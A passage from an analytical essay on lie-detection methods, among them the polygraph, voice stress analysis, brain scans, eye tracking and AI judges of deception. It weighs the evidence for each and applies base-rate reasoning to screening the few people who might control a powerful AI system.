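Examiners' competence varies too. Honts and colleagues complain that only 26 American states license polygraph examiners, that professional standards are mostly advisory, and that many examiners trained at unaccredited schools. Iacono (2024) recalls in *Psychology and the lie detector industry* that David Lykken, who devised the concealed information test, had hoped fifty years earlier that psychologists would take charge of the field, but they never did.

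### Deterrence and admissions

The best argument for polygraph screening is that it can be useful even if the readings are inaccurate, as long as people believe the machine works. Some will decide not to leak secrets, some unsuitable candidates will not apply, and others will admit to things during the interview. Cumming cites a 1983 congressional study which found that the CIA and the NSA used the polygraph mainly to encourage admissions. The NSA's adjudicators cared most about what people told the examiner before and after the test.

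Polygraph tests do lead people to admit things. Honts and Thurber cite a Defense Department programme in which more than 90 percent of failed tests led to relevant admissions. That figure leaves out everyone who passed while hiding something. It also does not measure how serious the admissions were, and agencies count small breaches of the rules as well as large ones.

Britain has tested the argument more carefully, on convicted sex offenders under supervision. Grubin described a small pilot in which nearly all the volunteers disclosed something new, and about a third of these disclosures were relevant to the risk they posed. In a larger study, supervisors received about five times as many new and relevant disclosures in areas that used the polygraph as in areas that did not. The government then ran a trial of compulsory testing, which the University of Kent evaluated, and introduced the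 tests nationally in 2014.

Vrij accepts that offenders disclose more, but he told the CREST audience that polygraph testing has had no effect on reoffending, which is what really matters. He also asked whether a good interview without a polygraph would do just as well. The polygraph usually comes last, and any extra interview is likely to produce something new. The comparison between areas does not fully rule this out, unless supervisors in the areas without a polygraph also held an extra interview. Offenders may also admit to something minor to satisfy the examiner and keep quiet about anything that would send them back to prison.

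The National Research Council committee had raised a similar doubt. It found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with a fake one they believe is real. If there is no difference, the belief produces the admissions, and the accuracy of the readings hardly matters. The committee thought the polygraph probably does prompt admissions, but it had seen no direct scientific measurement of this benefit. It also warned that the benefit would shrink as people learned how weak the evidence for the polygraph is.

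Polygraph bluffs also have drawbacks. In 2016 an FBI official testified that the bureau cared far more about missing guilty people than about failing innocent ones. Honts later analysed how the FBI used the polygraph in criminal investigations, and estimated that 83 percent of the innocent people it tested would be interrogated, and so risk confessing falsely. In a security agency, passing a guilty person may be the more dangerous mistake. If officials believe in the polygraph as firmly as they want their staff to, they may stop watching people who have passed.

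This argument is weaker still for controllers of advanced AI. The bluff works only on people who believe the polygraph works, and many of these controllers are scientists or engineers who can read the research. People can also admit only to what has already happened, so an executive who has not yet thought of seizing power has nothing to admit and no reason to be nervous.

### The Energy Department's retreat

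The Energy Department began a polygraph screening programme in 1999, after intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen secrets from the department's nuclear weapons laboratories. The department planned to test about 3,000 people, but in October 1999 Congress made the programme compulsory and extended it to 13,000. That December, after laboratory staff protested, the Energy Secretary announced that testing about 800 would be enough, but in 2000 Congress expanded the programme again, to about 20,000 people.

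Many scientists at the laboratories detested the polygraph. An expert panel told the House intelligence committee in 2000 that attitudes there ranged from cautious, rational doubt to emotional and irrational hostility. The panel explained that scientists are used to precise and reliable techniques, and that the polygraph isn't one. It still considered the polygraph useful as one tool among several, but said that it would not work until the people who had to take it accepted it.

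After the National Research Council's review, the Energy Department initially kept the programme. The Energy Secretary, Spencer Abraham, announced the decision in April 2003, citing the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. Five months later his deputy recommended limiting compulsory screening to about 4,500 people. When the department asked for comments on a revised plan in 2005, only one of the ten sources that responded supported its reliance on the polygraph.

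The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) abolished general polygraph screening without a specific cause. People in high-risk positions still face a security evaluation every five years, but it starts with a review of their files. They must take a polygraph only if that review raises concerns about foreign ties, if another agency requires it for joint work or a posting, if the department selects them at random, or if it is investigating a specific incident. The department may not punish anyone or deny them access solely because of a polygraph result. The department told the Congressional Research Service (2007) that these changes had cut the number of people covered from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500.

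The department kept some testing partly because it believed Congress had not allowed it to stop altogether. It justified the random tests as a deterrent, arguing that employees cannot predict them. Most of the other tests now follow a particular concern or incident, which is closer to the use with the strongest evidence. The polygraph rules were still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations.

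The same rules could not carry over unchanged to AI laboratories. Federal law lets the government test contractors' employees who have access to top-secret information, which could include some staff at an AI company with defence contracts. That exception would not cover their colleagues on unclassified projects, even if those colleagues were building the company's most powerful system.

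## Do voice analysis, brain scans and AI detect lies better?

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act also covers voice stress analysers and similar devices, so most private American employers, including AI laboratories, may not use those on job applicants either. Governments may, and companies have been selling them newer lie detectors for decades. The sellers often claim very high accuracy, but independent tests have not supported these claims. Voice analysis performs about as well as chance. Brain scans can separate lies from truths in some laboratory experiments, but they are much less dependable for judging one person with something to lose. AI has the most room to improve, but researchers have few verified examples of high-stakes lies to train it on.

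### Voice stress analysis

Voice stress analysis is software meant to detect stress or deception from the sound of a voice. It appeals to security agencies because it needs no sensors on the body and can be used on a recording or a phone call. According to the original theory, stress suppresses microtremors, tiny involuntary vibrations in the muscles that produce speech, and this changes the pitch of the voice too slightly for anyone to hear. The software looks for this change and reports stress if it finds it, and the operator decides whether the stress means the person is lying.

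The linguist Mark Liberman wrote in Language Log's *Speech-based "lie detection"?* that, as far as he knew, nobody had clearly shown that microtremors exist in the larynx, or shown how to separate them from everything else that makes pitch vary at similar speeds. Even software that measured stress perfectly would share the polygraph's main weakness, since honest people feel stress too.

The Israeli company Nemesysco sells a different method, layered voice analysis. In its marketing, the company promised to analyse a speaker's "complete emotional structure" from small changes in the sound wave, and said the method did not use microtremors. According to a critic quoted in Schneier on Security's *Lie Detector Charlatans*, the company also suggested it could detect evil intent among airline passengers with 98 percent success.

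Two phoneticians, Anders Eriksson and Francisco Lacerda, examined the method in 2007, largely by reading its patent. The program counts tiny spikes and flat stretches in the digitised sound wave, and these depend heavily on how the equipment converts the sound into numbers. They concluded that any qualified speech scientist with some knowledge of computers could see that the method had no scientific validity. Their article, published in a journal of forensic speech science, had the word "charlatanry" in its title. Nemesysco threatened legal action and the publisher took the article off its website, but this did not refute the criticism. Still, the product would have to be tested to find out whether it works, because a badly explained method might still pick up something useful.

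James Harnsberger, Harry Hollien and colleagues tested Nemesysco's voice analysis system with Defense Department funding and published the results in 2009. They recruited 24 men and 24 women with strong views on some issue and had them argue forcefully against those views, believing that their peers would see or hear them. The researchers also varied the level of stress, so the recordings included equal numbers of calm truths, calm lies, stressed truths and stressed lies. Two teams analysed the recordings with the system without knowing which were which. One team consisted of scientists the company had trained, and the other of experienced instructors it had supplied.

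According to the abstract that Language Log reprinted, the two teams flagged between 42 and 56 percent of the lies and between 40 and 65 percent of the truthful statements. A result like that is useless for vetting. If an agency tested 100 liars and 100 honest people and the software flagged half of each group, half of the flagged people would be liars, the same proportion as among everyone tested.

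Other tests had similar results. Two researchers at the Defense Intelligence Agency reviewed about two dozen studies of voice stress products, covering 30 years, and found that the products generally did no better than chance. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, called the approach "useless", the Federation of American Scientists reported. JASON added that a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil would be much cheaper and could still frighten people into telling the truth.

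A jail study in Oklahoma suggests that the joke has some truth in it. With funding from the US Justice Department, Kelly Damphousse and colleagues asked more than 300 recently arrested people about their drug use and ran their answers through two voice analysis programs, one of them Nemesysco's. The arrestees also gave urine samples, which showed who had lied about recent use. The design is unusually good because the arrestees decided for themselves whether to lie, and the urine test did not depend on anyone's confession. The programs flagged about 15 percent of the liars and 8 percent of the truthful people. That is little better than picking people at random, which would flag the same share of both groups.

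But only about 14 percent of the arrestees lied about recent drug use, compared with about 40 percent in earlier research without the software. This comparison is weaker evidence than the urine tests because the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, it fits the argument that a lie detector can make people more honest if they believe it works.

### Brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen levels, which show roughly where the brain is working harder. To study lying, researchers scan people while they tell the truth and while they lie, then subtract one pattern of activity from the other. In theory, lying takes extra mental work because the liar has to hold back the true answer while producing a false one. According to Scientific American's *Exposing Lies* (2006), the psychiatrist Daniel Langleben found differences between lying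 and truth-telling in the anterior cingulate gyrus and part of the left prefrontal cortex, two regions associated with mental conflict.

Some psychologists object that mental conflict is not the same as lying. A person might experience conflict while considering a lie but then tell the truth. They might also have to think hard to answer honestly when asked whether they would ever misuse a powerful AI system.

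Another difficulty is that scientists usually average the scans of many people, while a lie detector has to work on one person's brain, and brains vary a lot. An average difference can be real even if you can infer little from it about any one person. For example, men are taller than women on average, but you cannot reliably tell someone's sex from their height.

In a 2005 experiment, Andrew Kozel and colleagues told volunteers to take either a ring or a watch and then deny during a brain scan that they had taken anything. The researchers developed their method on one group and tested it on another, and it correctly identified the object taken by 28 of 31 people, or 90 percent. But every volunteer had taken one of the two objects, so the scan only had to show which of two denials was false. Someone vetting an employee needs to know whether the person is lying at all.

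An American court examined the evidence in *United States v. Semrau*. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of defrauding public health insurance programmes, wanted to show the jury fMRI results as proof that he had not meant to cheat. Steven Laken, the head of Cephos, had scanned him while he answered questions about two kinds of billing. The first scan indicated he was truthful about one kind, and the second indicated he was lying about the other. Laken blamed the second result on tiredness, retested him on that subject with shorter questions, and judged him truthful.

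The trial court excluded the evidence, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2012. The judges noted that nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory and that scientists did not generally accept it for use in real cases. Semrau was also in his sixties, older than the people in the studies. Laken acknowledged that in one study the method had wrongly classified about 60 to 70 percent of truthful people as lying. He also said he could assess only whether Semrau was truthful overall, not whether any particular answer was true.

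These are serious problems for vetting too. An agency would want to know which answer was false so it could investigate. And if a chief executive is paying for their own test, the examiner might repeat it until they pass.

Other researchers measure electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Lawrence Farwell sold a method called brain fingerprinting, which looks for the P300, a brain wave that appears when a person recognises something. An investigator might show a suspect photographs of several places, including the scene of the crime. This is a concealed information test with a different sensor, so it is just as unsuitable for routine screening. It can also mislead investigators. The psychologist Emanuel Donchin, who used to work with Farwell, pointed out that someone might react to a picture of a murder victim's green sweater because they had recently seen a similar one in a shop.

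Farwell cited about 170 scientific tests of his method. According to the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe, this meant that Farwell himself had tested 170 people, and by 2006 he had not let independent researchers confirm his results. Supporters also pointed to Terry Harrington, who took the test before Iowa's highest court reversed his murder conviction in 2003. Scientific American gave the test part of the credit, but the court based its decision on police reports that the prosecution had withheld and said it did not need to consider the brain evidence.

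### Eye tracking and remote sensors

Eye-tracking tests are cheaper and quicker. The best known is EyeDetect, made by the Utah company Converus. A person answers questions on a screen while infrared cameras record their eye movements and pupil size, and software turns these into a "credibility score". The idea is again that lying takes effort, and pupils widen slightly when people concentrate. But they also widen when people are anxious or find a question confusing.

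US Defense Department researchers began by testing whether the eyes could reveal deception as reliably as a polygraph. Biometric Update reported from budget documents that the project had reached live testing at the Defense Intelligence Agency by 2022. The evidence behind the product was thin. One of the company's own advisers said in 2020 that the database was still fairly small and came mostly from one laboratory, and that he would be reluctant to use the system in the field until others had replicated the results (The Intercept, 2023).

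Engineers have also tried to measure the body from a distance, using radar, lasers that detect the heartbeat, and cameras that detect changes in skin temperature. The JASON scientists found that most such technologies were unproven for detecting lies and that none was mature. A camera that measures a pulse accurately would spare people the polygraph's cuff and tubes, but the examiner would still have to work out why the pulse had risen.

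### The Pentagon's new polygraph

The Pentagon is nevertheless planning to combine remote sensors with AI. *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a budget request of $30.3 million over five years for a programme called Polygraph Next, or Polygraph+. Congress had not approved it by late September. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs background checks for the federal government, wants to vet staff and look for insider threats using sensors that do not touch the body and software that scores the readings.

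The department had already chosen two companies to build prototypes in 2023. One says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras. The other's system tracks head movements, facial temperature and pore activity.

According to Digital Trends' *The Pentagon wants an AI lie detector*, DCSA expects remote monitoring to make tests faster and help examiners attach the sensors more consistently. Automated scoring could also stop examiners from reading the same chart differently or letting their existing opinion of the person affect how they read it. But scores can be consistent and still wrong, and DCSA has published no evidence that machine learning overcomes the polygraph's basic limits.

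Besides sensors, the Pentagon researched AI that analyses text, voices and faces, according to internal slides from 2021 to 2025 described by Military Times. In one diagram from May 2025, a computer-generated interviewer questions an applicant for a security clearance. A camera and microphone feed the interview to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which help to estimate the applicant's emotional state while a human investigator watches and types in questions. The goal on another slide was to interpret people's feelings with 75 percent accuracy. The Air Force had trained an early model to spot deceptive language, partly using text from Twitter and Reddit.

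DCSA then distanced itself from much of this after questions about criticism from scientists and national security lawyers. In a statement that Military Times reported in October 2026, it said its active research did not include language models, voice analysis or facial expression analysis, although the department would keep watching those fields.

Despite the statement, the Pentagon may still be pursuing AI lie detection. The agency did not address the other models its researchers had been developing to find deceptive patterns in speech and writing, and it declined to explain the scope of the current project. The budget documents still include money for AI scoring. DCSA has most likely set aside the methods with the weakest scientific support and kept the plan to have software score signals from the body.

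### What the software learns from

A machine-learning lie detector needs examples of people already known to have lied or told the truth. It finds patterns that separate the two groups, then looks for those patterns in new people. Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026) reported that the legal scholar Marion Oswald doubts such examples exist for the polygraph, because nobody knows whether the results of past tests were right.

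Developers could train the software on past examiners' verdicts, but it would learn to imitate the examiners, including their mistakes. They could use only cases in which someone later confessed, but, as in Iacono's example, that would leave out the liars who beat the test, whom an agency most needs to catch. The remaining choice is to ask volunteers to lie in a laboratory, where the researchers know the truth because they arranged it. A Pentagon official told Defense News in July 2026 that the Pentagon's models learned mainly from such studies, according to the Military Times article.

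Staged lies differ from real ones. The volunteers have permission to lie, and little happens to them if they are caught. They usually prepare a short story about something trivial, while a spy may have rehearsed a cover story for months and told it to friends. The honest volunteers have no career at stake, so they may be more relaxed than an honest employee accused of leaking secrets. Software that learned to tell relaxed people from tense ones could do very well in the laboratory and then wrongly flag that employee as a liar.

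The software can also learn patterns that have nothing to do with lying. If all the recordings come from one laboratory, it may pick up the questions, the lighting or the way students at that university talk. Developers normally set aside some of their recordings for a final test, but if those come from the same laboratory, the same patterns will help the software on that test too. A fair test would use different people, in a different place, who had chosen whether to lie about something that mattered to them. Voice analysis programs failed in the jail study, which came close to such a test.

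Earlier AI systems did not get past this stage. A program called Silent Talker used video of a person's face to calculate a score for lying, and a European project called iBorderCtrl adopted it for use at borders. Clubic's *Le Pentagone veut moderniser son polygraphe avec l’IA* reports that both have since disappeared. An American system called AVATAR also disappeared. MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) judged the psychology behind such systems even weaker than the research behind the polygraph.

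### Language models as judges of honesty

Language models might do better because they can follow both what a person says and how they say it. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, tested this in 12 studies with Google's gemini-1.5-flash. They had the model play more than 19,000 different people, according to Michigan State University (2025), and judge whether real humans were lying. They varied the length and type of the statements, the share that were lies, and whether the model received video with sound or only sound.

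The model was most accurate on statements about how people felt about their friends, but even there it was right only 57.7 percent of the time. It classified 71.7 percent of those statements as true. In interrogations of people suspected of cheating, it classified more than three-quarters of them as liars. Its results depended heavily on the situation, and an innocent person under interrogation could easily be classified as a liar.

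Its worst result came from a set of interviews that people judge correctly more than 70 percent of the time. When the share of liars was realistic, the model was right in only 15.9 percent of cases. It probably scored so far below 50 percent because it accused nearly everyone in a group that was mostly honest. For example, if 10 of 100 people are lying and a judge accuses 90 percent of them all regardless of what they say, the judge catches 9 of the liars but clears only 9 of the 90 honest people. That judge is right about 18 people out of 100.

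Other studies found that models judge too many statements to be true. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, people and language models made nearly 1,000 judgements. The people were right 50 to 53 percent of the time and judged about 60 percent of the statements true, while the models judged 67 to 99 percent true. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025) compared eight models over 4,800 judgements. Models that work through a problem step by step before answering were less biased towards judging statements true than the other models, but still more biased than people. Several advanced models were good at recognising true statements but poor at recognising lies, which is a weakness when screening for spies.

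The models behind these numbers date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so the numbers don't set a limit on what AI can do. According to Military Times, however, Markowitz said that there are no reliable cues to deception and that he had seen no evidence that either humans or AI could get around this. If a lie leaves no trace in someone's voice or face, a more capable model will not find one there. But people did well on the interviews where the model did worst, so those interviews must have contained something useful that the model missed and a better one might find.

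A moderately accurate lie detector could also do harm by changing how people treat one another. Nils Köbis and colleagues trained a program to spot lies in written statements, and it was correct about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 46 percent for people. They then asked 2,040 people to judge one statement each and gave some of them access to the program. Benke's *AI Increases Lie Accusations, Changing How We Trust and Detect Deception* reports that people, who are normally reluctant to call someone a liar, made more accusations when the program was available. Only 31 percent of those who could ask for its advice did so, but most of them followed it. The Pentagon describes its planned software as an aid to human investigators. This study suggests some investigators would defer to it, even though it would be wrong about many people.

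AI may be more useful for checking what people say against other evidence. *Lie Detection* describes promising results from interviews in which investigators hear a suspect's full account before revealing, piece by piece, what they already know. A guilty person who does not know what the investigators have found is more likely to contradict it. AI could help by searching messages, access logs and travel records for facts that conflict with an engineer's account. But the method needs independent evidence, so it suits questions about past acts, such as whether someone copied files last year.

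## What does a test result tell us when only a few people are screened?

Every lie detector makes mistakes, and how much they matter depends on how many of the people tested are guilty. The National Research Council showed this with an imaginary agency that gives a polygraph to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The same reasoning applies to any other test, including voice software and questionnaires.

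If the agency fails people on fairly weak signs, a setting the committee called "suspicious", 8 of the 10 spies fail (a sensitivity of 80 percent), but so do 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees (a false-positive rate of 16 percent). About 1 in 200 of the 1,606 people who fail is a spy.

With a "friendly" setting, only 39 loyal employees fail, a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent. But only 2 of the 10 spies fail, a sensitivity of 20 percent. The other 8 keep their jobs and can now say they passed a polygraph. The results are correct for more than 99.5 percent of employees, but passing everyone without a test would be correct for 99.9 percent.

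The committee's assumptions were generous to the polygraph, with a test more accurate than the committee expected in practice and spies who did nothing to beat it. Agencies also seemed to prefer thresholds that flagged few people. The Defense Department reported that only 3 percent of 8,784 counterintelligence polygraphs had produced significant reactions or information. The National Research Council thought that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years, would probably have got through three such tests without being caught in time.

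Keifer (2001), in *The Polygraph and Security Screening*, disagreed. He thought Hanssen would almost certainly have reacted to the test, and that an agency could be 99.99 percent confident in clearing someone who passed. But he also assumed that at most 3 employees in 10,000 were spies. The agency could therefore be 99.97 percent confident in an employee picked at random, so the test adds very little. Keifer put the chance that someone who fails is a spy at 2.9 percent. That figure requires the test to be right 99 percent of the time, the top of his range. At 90 percent, the bottom of his range, the chance drops to about 0.3 percent.

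### Ten candidates for control

Now suppose ten people are candidates to control a powerful AI system. We don't know how many would abuse it, but the share could be far higher than 1 in 1,000, because the temptation is much greater and people who want power may be more likely to compete for it.

Presidents offer a rough comparison. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* traced 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. At least a third of those who reached the end of their permitted time in office tried to stay longer, and outside the strongest democracies about half did. This suggests that wanting to keep power is common among people who have it, though it doesn't measure untrustworthiness. None of these presidents openly ignored the constitution, and about two-thirds of the attempts involved amending it, sometimes perhaps with the voters' support.

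Personality research gives a lower figure, but for psychopathy. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples and estimated that 4.5 percent of adults are psychopathic, with higher rates in samples from organisations. This doesn't measure how many people would seize power, because many psychopaths never will and some people who would are not psychopaths.

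For the example, assume a base rate of 20 percent and use the suspicious setting, with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 16 percent. Bayes' rule shows how a test result should change our estimate that someone is untrustworthy. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

Probability after a fail = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Probability after a pass = *b*(1 − *s*) / (*b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

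Suppose there are 1,000 candidates like these, of whom 200 are untrustworthy. Of the untrustworthy candidates, 160 fail the test and 40 pass. Of the 800 trustworthy candidates, 128 fail and 672 pass. So 160 of the 288 people who fail are untrustworthy, or about 56 percent, compared with 40 of the 712 who pass, or about 6 percent.

The same test that was nearly useless for accusing anyone in the agency is quite informative here. An agency employee who failed had a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy, but a candidate who fails is more likely than not to be untrustworthy. The usual objection to screening, that almost everyone who fails is innocent, depends on a low base rate. According to the National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, a test that catches 80 percent of the guilty produces about 200 false alarms for each correct one when 1 person in 1,000 is guilty, but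 only about 2 when 1 in 10 is guilty.

A pass is less reassuring when there are ten candidates. Each has a 4 percent chance of being untrustworthy and passing (20 percent of 20 percent). If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one untrustworthy candidate passes is about 34 percent (1 minus 0.96 to the tenth power).

The results for other base rates, with the same test, are:

| Assumed base rate | Chance that someone who fails is untrustworthy | Chance that someone who passes is untrustworthy | Chance that at least one of ten is untrustworthy and passes |
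|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 21% | 1% | 10% |
| 20% | 56% | 6% | 34% |
| 33% | 71% | 11% | 50% |
| 50% | 83% | 19% | 65% |

The relevant risk depends on how many people get power. If the company needs one controller and picks at random from those who passed, the risk that the controller is untrustworthy is 6 percent. If everyone who passes gets enough access to cause a catastrophe alone, the risk that at least one of them is untrustworthy is 34 percent.

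### Countermeasures and second chances

The calculations so far assume that untrustworthy candidates don't try to beat the test. Suppose that countermeasures halve its sensitivity, to 40 percent, and that honest candidates pass as often as before. Each candidate now has a 12 percent chance of being untrustworthy and passing, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so rises from 34 to about 72 percent. Someone who passes has a 15 percent chance of being untrustworthy, not much below the 20 percent chance before the test.

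Second chances have a similar effect. Keifer recommended retesting people who react, to clear the innocent, and Steven Laken scanned Lorne Semrau again after an unfavourable result. Suppose that each candidate may take the test up to three times and needs to pass only once. If the attempts are independent, the share of honest candidates who fail drops from 16 percent to 0.4 percent. But an untrustworthy candidate's chance of passing rises from 20 percent to 49 percent, and the chance that at least one untrustworthy candidate among the ten gets through rises to about 64 percent.

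With both countermeasures and three attempts, it reaches 87 percent. A candidate who passes then has a 19 percent chance of being untrustworthy, so we have learned almost nothing from the test.

Repeated tests of the same person are probably not independent, however. Someone who passes because they stay calm under questioning will probably stay calm next time, and someone whose body gives them away may fail every time. If every attempt gave the same result as the first, the risk would stay at 34 percent. The risk should therefore lie between 34 and 64 percent, unless candidates learn from each attempt, which would raise it.

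The company could instead require candidates to pass all three tests. If the tests were independent, the chance that any untrustworthy candidate got through would fall below 2 percent, although about 41 percent of honest candidates would fail. But the protection shrinks quickly when tests make the same mistakes. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) calculated this effect for automated tests that an AI model must pass before its release. In one example, ensuring that 99 percent of the models that passed were acceptable took 8 tests if they were independent, 74 if their errors had a correlation of 0.3, and 5,182 if the correlation was 0.5. Requiring all 5,182 meant rejecting more than nine out of ten good models.

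Pollanen's numbers are for AI models, not people, and they depend on the chosen error rates. But the same logic applies to screening people. Three polygraphs in a row provide less information than one polygraph combined with a search of bank records and interviews with former colleagues, because a candidate who can fool one examiner can probably fool the next.

### Which of these numbers are guesses

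All of the inputs are assumptions. The 20 percent base rate is a guess, and so is the effect of countermeasures. The committee found that some countermeasures can work in the laboratory, but had no figure for how much they would help a spy. The sensitivity and false-positive rate come from the committee's hypothetical agency, and the evidence on real screening is too limited to replace them.

The example also treats the candidates as independent, which they may not be. A chief executive who chooses his closest colleagues may choose people who share his ambitions. That makes it less likely that at least one untrustworthy person among the ten passes, but more likely that several do, and they could work together.

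The calculation also assumes that the test catches 80 percent of untrustworthy people, but at best it catches 80 percent of liars. Suppose that half of the untrustworthy candidates have not yet thought of abusing power, so they are not lying when they deny planning to. If they react as honest people do, only 16 percent of them fail. The test then catches 48 percent of untrustworthy candidates overall, and the chance that at least one of the ten gets through is about two-thirds, even if nobody uses a countermeasure.

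Researchers can't settle these questions by testing more volunteers. The National Research Council found no studies of tests on spies or terrorists, even though the police catch some of them. There are no past abusers of unprecedented power to study at all, and we could identify some only by letting people abuse it. Even then, a few cases would not be enough. If ten known abusers took the test and all failed, the test would look perfect, but a test that catches only three-quarters of abusers would get the same result about 6 percent of the time.

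### What the mistakes cost

Whether a 6 percent risk is acceptable depends on how bad it is to appoint an untrustworthy person and how bad it is to reject an honest one. The National Research Council considered the harm from an undetected spy the hardest to estimate, because some spies do almost no harm and others give away invaluable secrets. An agency can survive mistakenly trusting a low-level spy who is caught early. Many of the 139 Americans charged with spying between 1940 and 1994 were low-level staff who needed money and naively tried to sell something, and 38 percent of the spies caught since 1978 were caught on their first attempt.

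Rejecting honest people also does harm, especially when they are current employees whose skills would take years to replace. In our example, on average about 1.3 of the ten candidates would be honest but fail the test, and there is a 75 percent chance that at least one would. An AI company could lose one of the few people able to notice what an untrustworthy colleague is doing.

Of the 1,000 imaginary candidates, those who pass include about 17 honest people for each untrustworthy one. If appointing one untrustworthy person does more harm than rejecting 17 honest ones, we should reject even the people who pass. Those who fail include less than one honest person for each untrustworthy one, so we should appoint them only if appointing an untrustworthy person does less harm than rejecting an honest one. The test can change our decision only when the harm from appointing an untrustworthy person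 lies between these two limits.

For many jobs, it probably does. But a permanent seizure of power would be far worse than losing 17 good candidates, so by this reasoning nobody who passed would be safe enough to have unchecked control. If a company builds the technology, though, somebody will control it, and rejecting everyone may leave control with whoever already has it.

### Is weak evidence still worth having?

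If somebody has to be in charge, a candidate with a 6 percent chance of being untrustworthy is much better than one with a 20 percent chance. If all ten candidates got power without a test, the chance that at least one was untrustworthy would be 89 percent. The test lowers it to 34 percent. This is the best case for imperfect screening, because the low base rates that make it fail in a large agency may not apply.

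A failed test is also easier to act on when the group is small. Keifer valued screening because it leaves fewer people to investigate. In the agency 1,606 people failed, but among ten candidates about three would, and investigators could look closely at each of them. But they could also look closely at all ten without a polygraph, and nobody has shown how much the polygraph would add.

The main danger is that people trust a pass too much. After talking to officials at several agencies, the National Research Council reported a widespread belief that someone who passes is "cleared" of suspicion. It warned that agencies might then relax their other precautions. A board whose chief executive had just passed might likewise stop asking for documents or ignore an engineer's complaint.

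We can estimate how much supervisors would have to relax to cancel the test's benefit. Suppose they normally fail to stop one in five untrustworthy controllers. Without a test, an appointed candidate has a 4 percent chance of being untrustworthy and not being stopped. With a test that works as assumed, the risk for someone who passes stays below 4 percent unless supervisors fail to stop about 71 percent of untrustworthy controllers. But if countermeasures halve the test's sensitivity, that limit drops to about 26 percent, and supervisors who became only slightly less careful could leave everyone less safe than with no test.

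## How is screening evaded or corrupted?

Screening can fail because the person taking the test beats it, or because the people who run or order the test corrupt it. Researchers have mostly studied evasion. Corruption is probably the greater danger with powerful people, because someone who can choose the examiner or waive the test does not need to beat it.

### Experiments on countermeasures

Untrained people who try to beat a polygraph seem to gain nothing by it. For *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test*, Honts, Amato and Gordon (2001) recruited 192 people through newspaper advertisements and had half of them steal an envelope containing a dollar. They then gave everyone a polygraph test and offered another dollar for passing. Afterwards, 90 percent of the thieves and 46 percent of the innocent people said they had used at least one countermeasure.

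Countermeasures made no difference to the thieves' scores. On a scale where positive scores suggest honesty, innocent people who tried countermeasures averaged −3.9, compared with +4.6 for those who did not. Countermeasures may not have caused all of that gap, because the most nervous people may also have been the most likely to try them.

Three instructors from the Defense Department's polygraph school used the charts to rate how likely it was that each person had used a countermeasure. They did no better than chance and seldom agreed with one another. Nearly half of the people they suspected of using one were innocent of the theft, about the same share as among everyone tested. Yet examiners have traditionally treated a countermeasure as proof of lying, and several agencies told the National Research Council that they may treat anyone caught using one as having failed the test.

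Two other experiments support the finding about untrained people. Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, found that 60 percent of their guilty volunteers had tried to beat the test, without success. Honts and Alloway (2007), in *Information Does Not Affect the Validity of a Comparison Question Test*, gave some volunteers a book about the polygraph, including possible countermeasures, and tested them a week later. Guilty volunteers with the book did no better than those without it. Each group had only ten people, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

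Expert coaching can help some guilty people beat a polygraph. In *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994) tested 120 people from the general community, 100 of them guilty of a mock crime, and trained 80 of the guilty in a countermeasure. Across this and similar experiments, about half of the guilty people who received expert training beat the test. Training also reduced the accuracy of the concealed information test, which checks whether someone recognises details of a crime, in a 40-person experiment reported in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test*.

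These results make it reasonable to assume, as in the example of the ten candidates, that countermeasures could halve a test's sensitivity. But they come mostly from one group of researchers, and the volunteers had trained only briefly and had little to gain or lose. The National Research Council wanted independent laboratories to repeat the work. It also found no studies of people with strong motives and long training, the people a security agency most needs to know about. Its committee asked federal agencies for classified research on the subject and received a classified briefing, but learned of no such research.

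The important difference is between people coached by experts and people who have only read about the test. A foreign intelligence service can coach its spies, and the head of a wealthy company could presumably hire a coach.

The committee cited three studies, two of them in prisons, that compared psychopaths with other people in polygraph tests. None found psychopaths harder to catch, although many people assume they can lie without reacting. The evidence is too thin to rule out a difference. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* links narcissism to greater use of countermeasures, but the guilty volunteers who used them felt no more successful than those who did not.

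### Two spies who passed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow for nine years before the FBI arrested him in February 1994. Within months of his first betrayals, the Soviet Union had executed or imprisoned many of the CIA's agents there. Ames passed CIA polygraphs in 1986 and 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards*. He also lived far beyond his salary, which he explained by telling the agency that his wife's family in Colombia was rich, and apparently nobody checked whether this was true.

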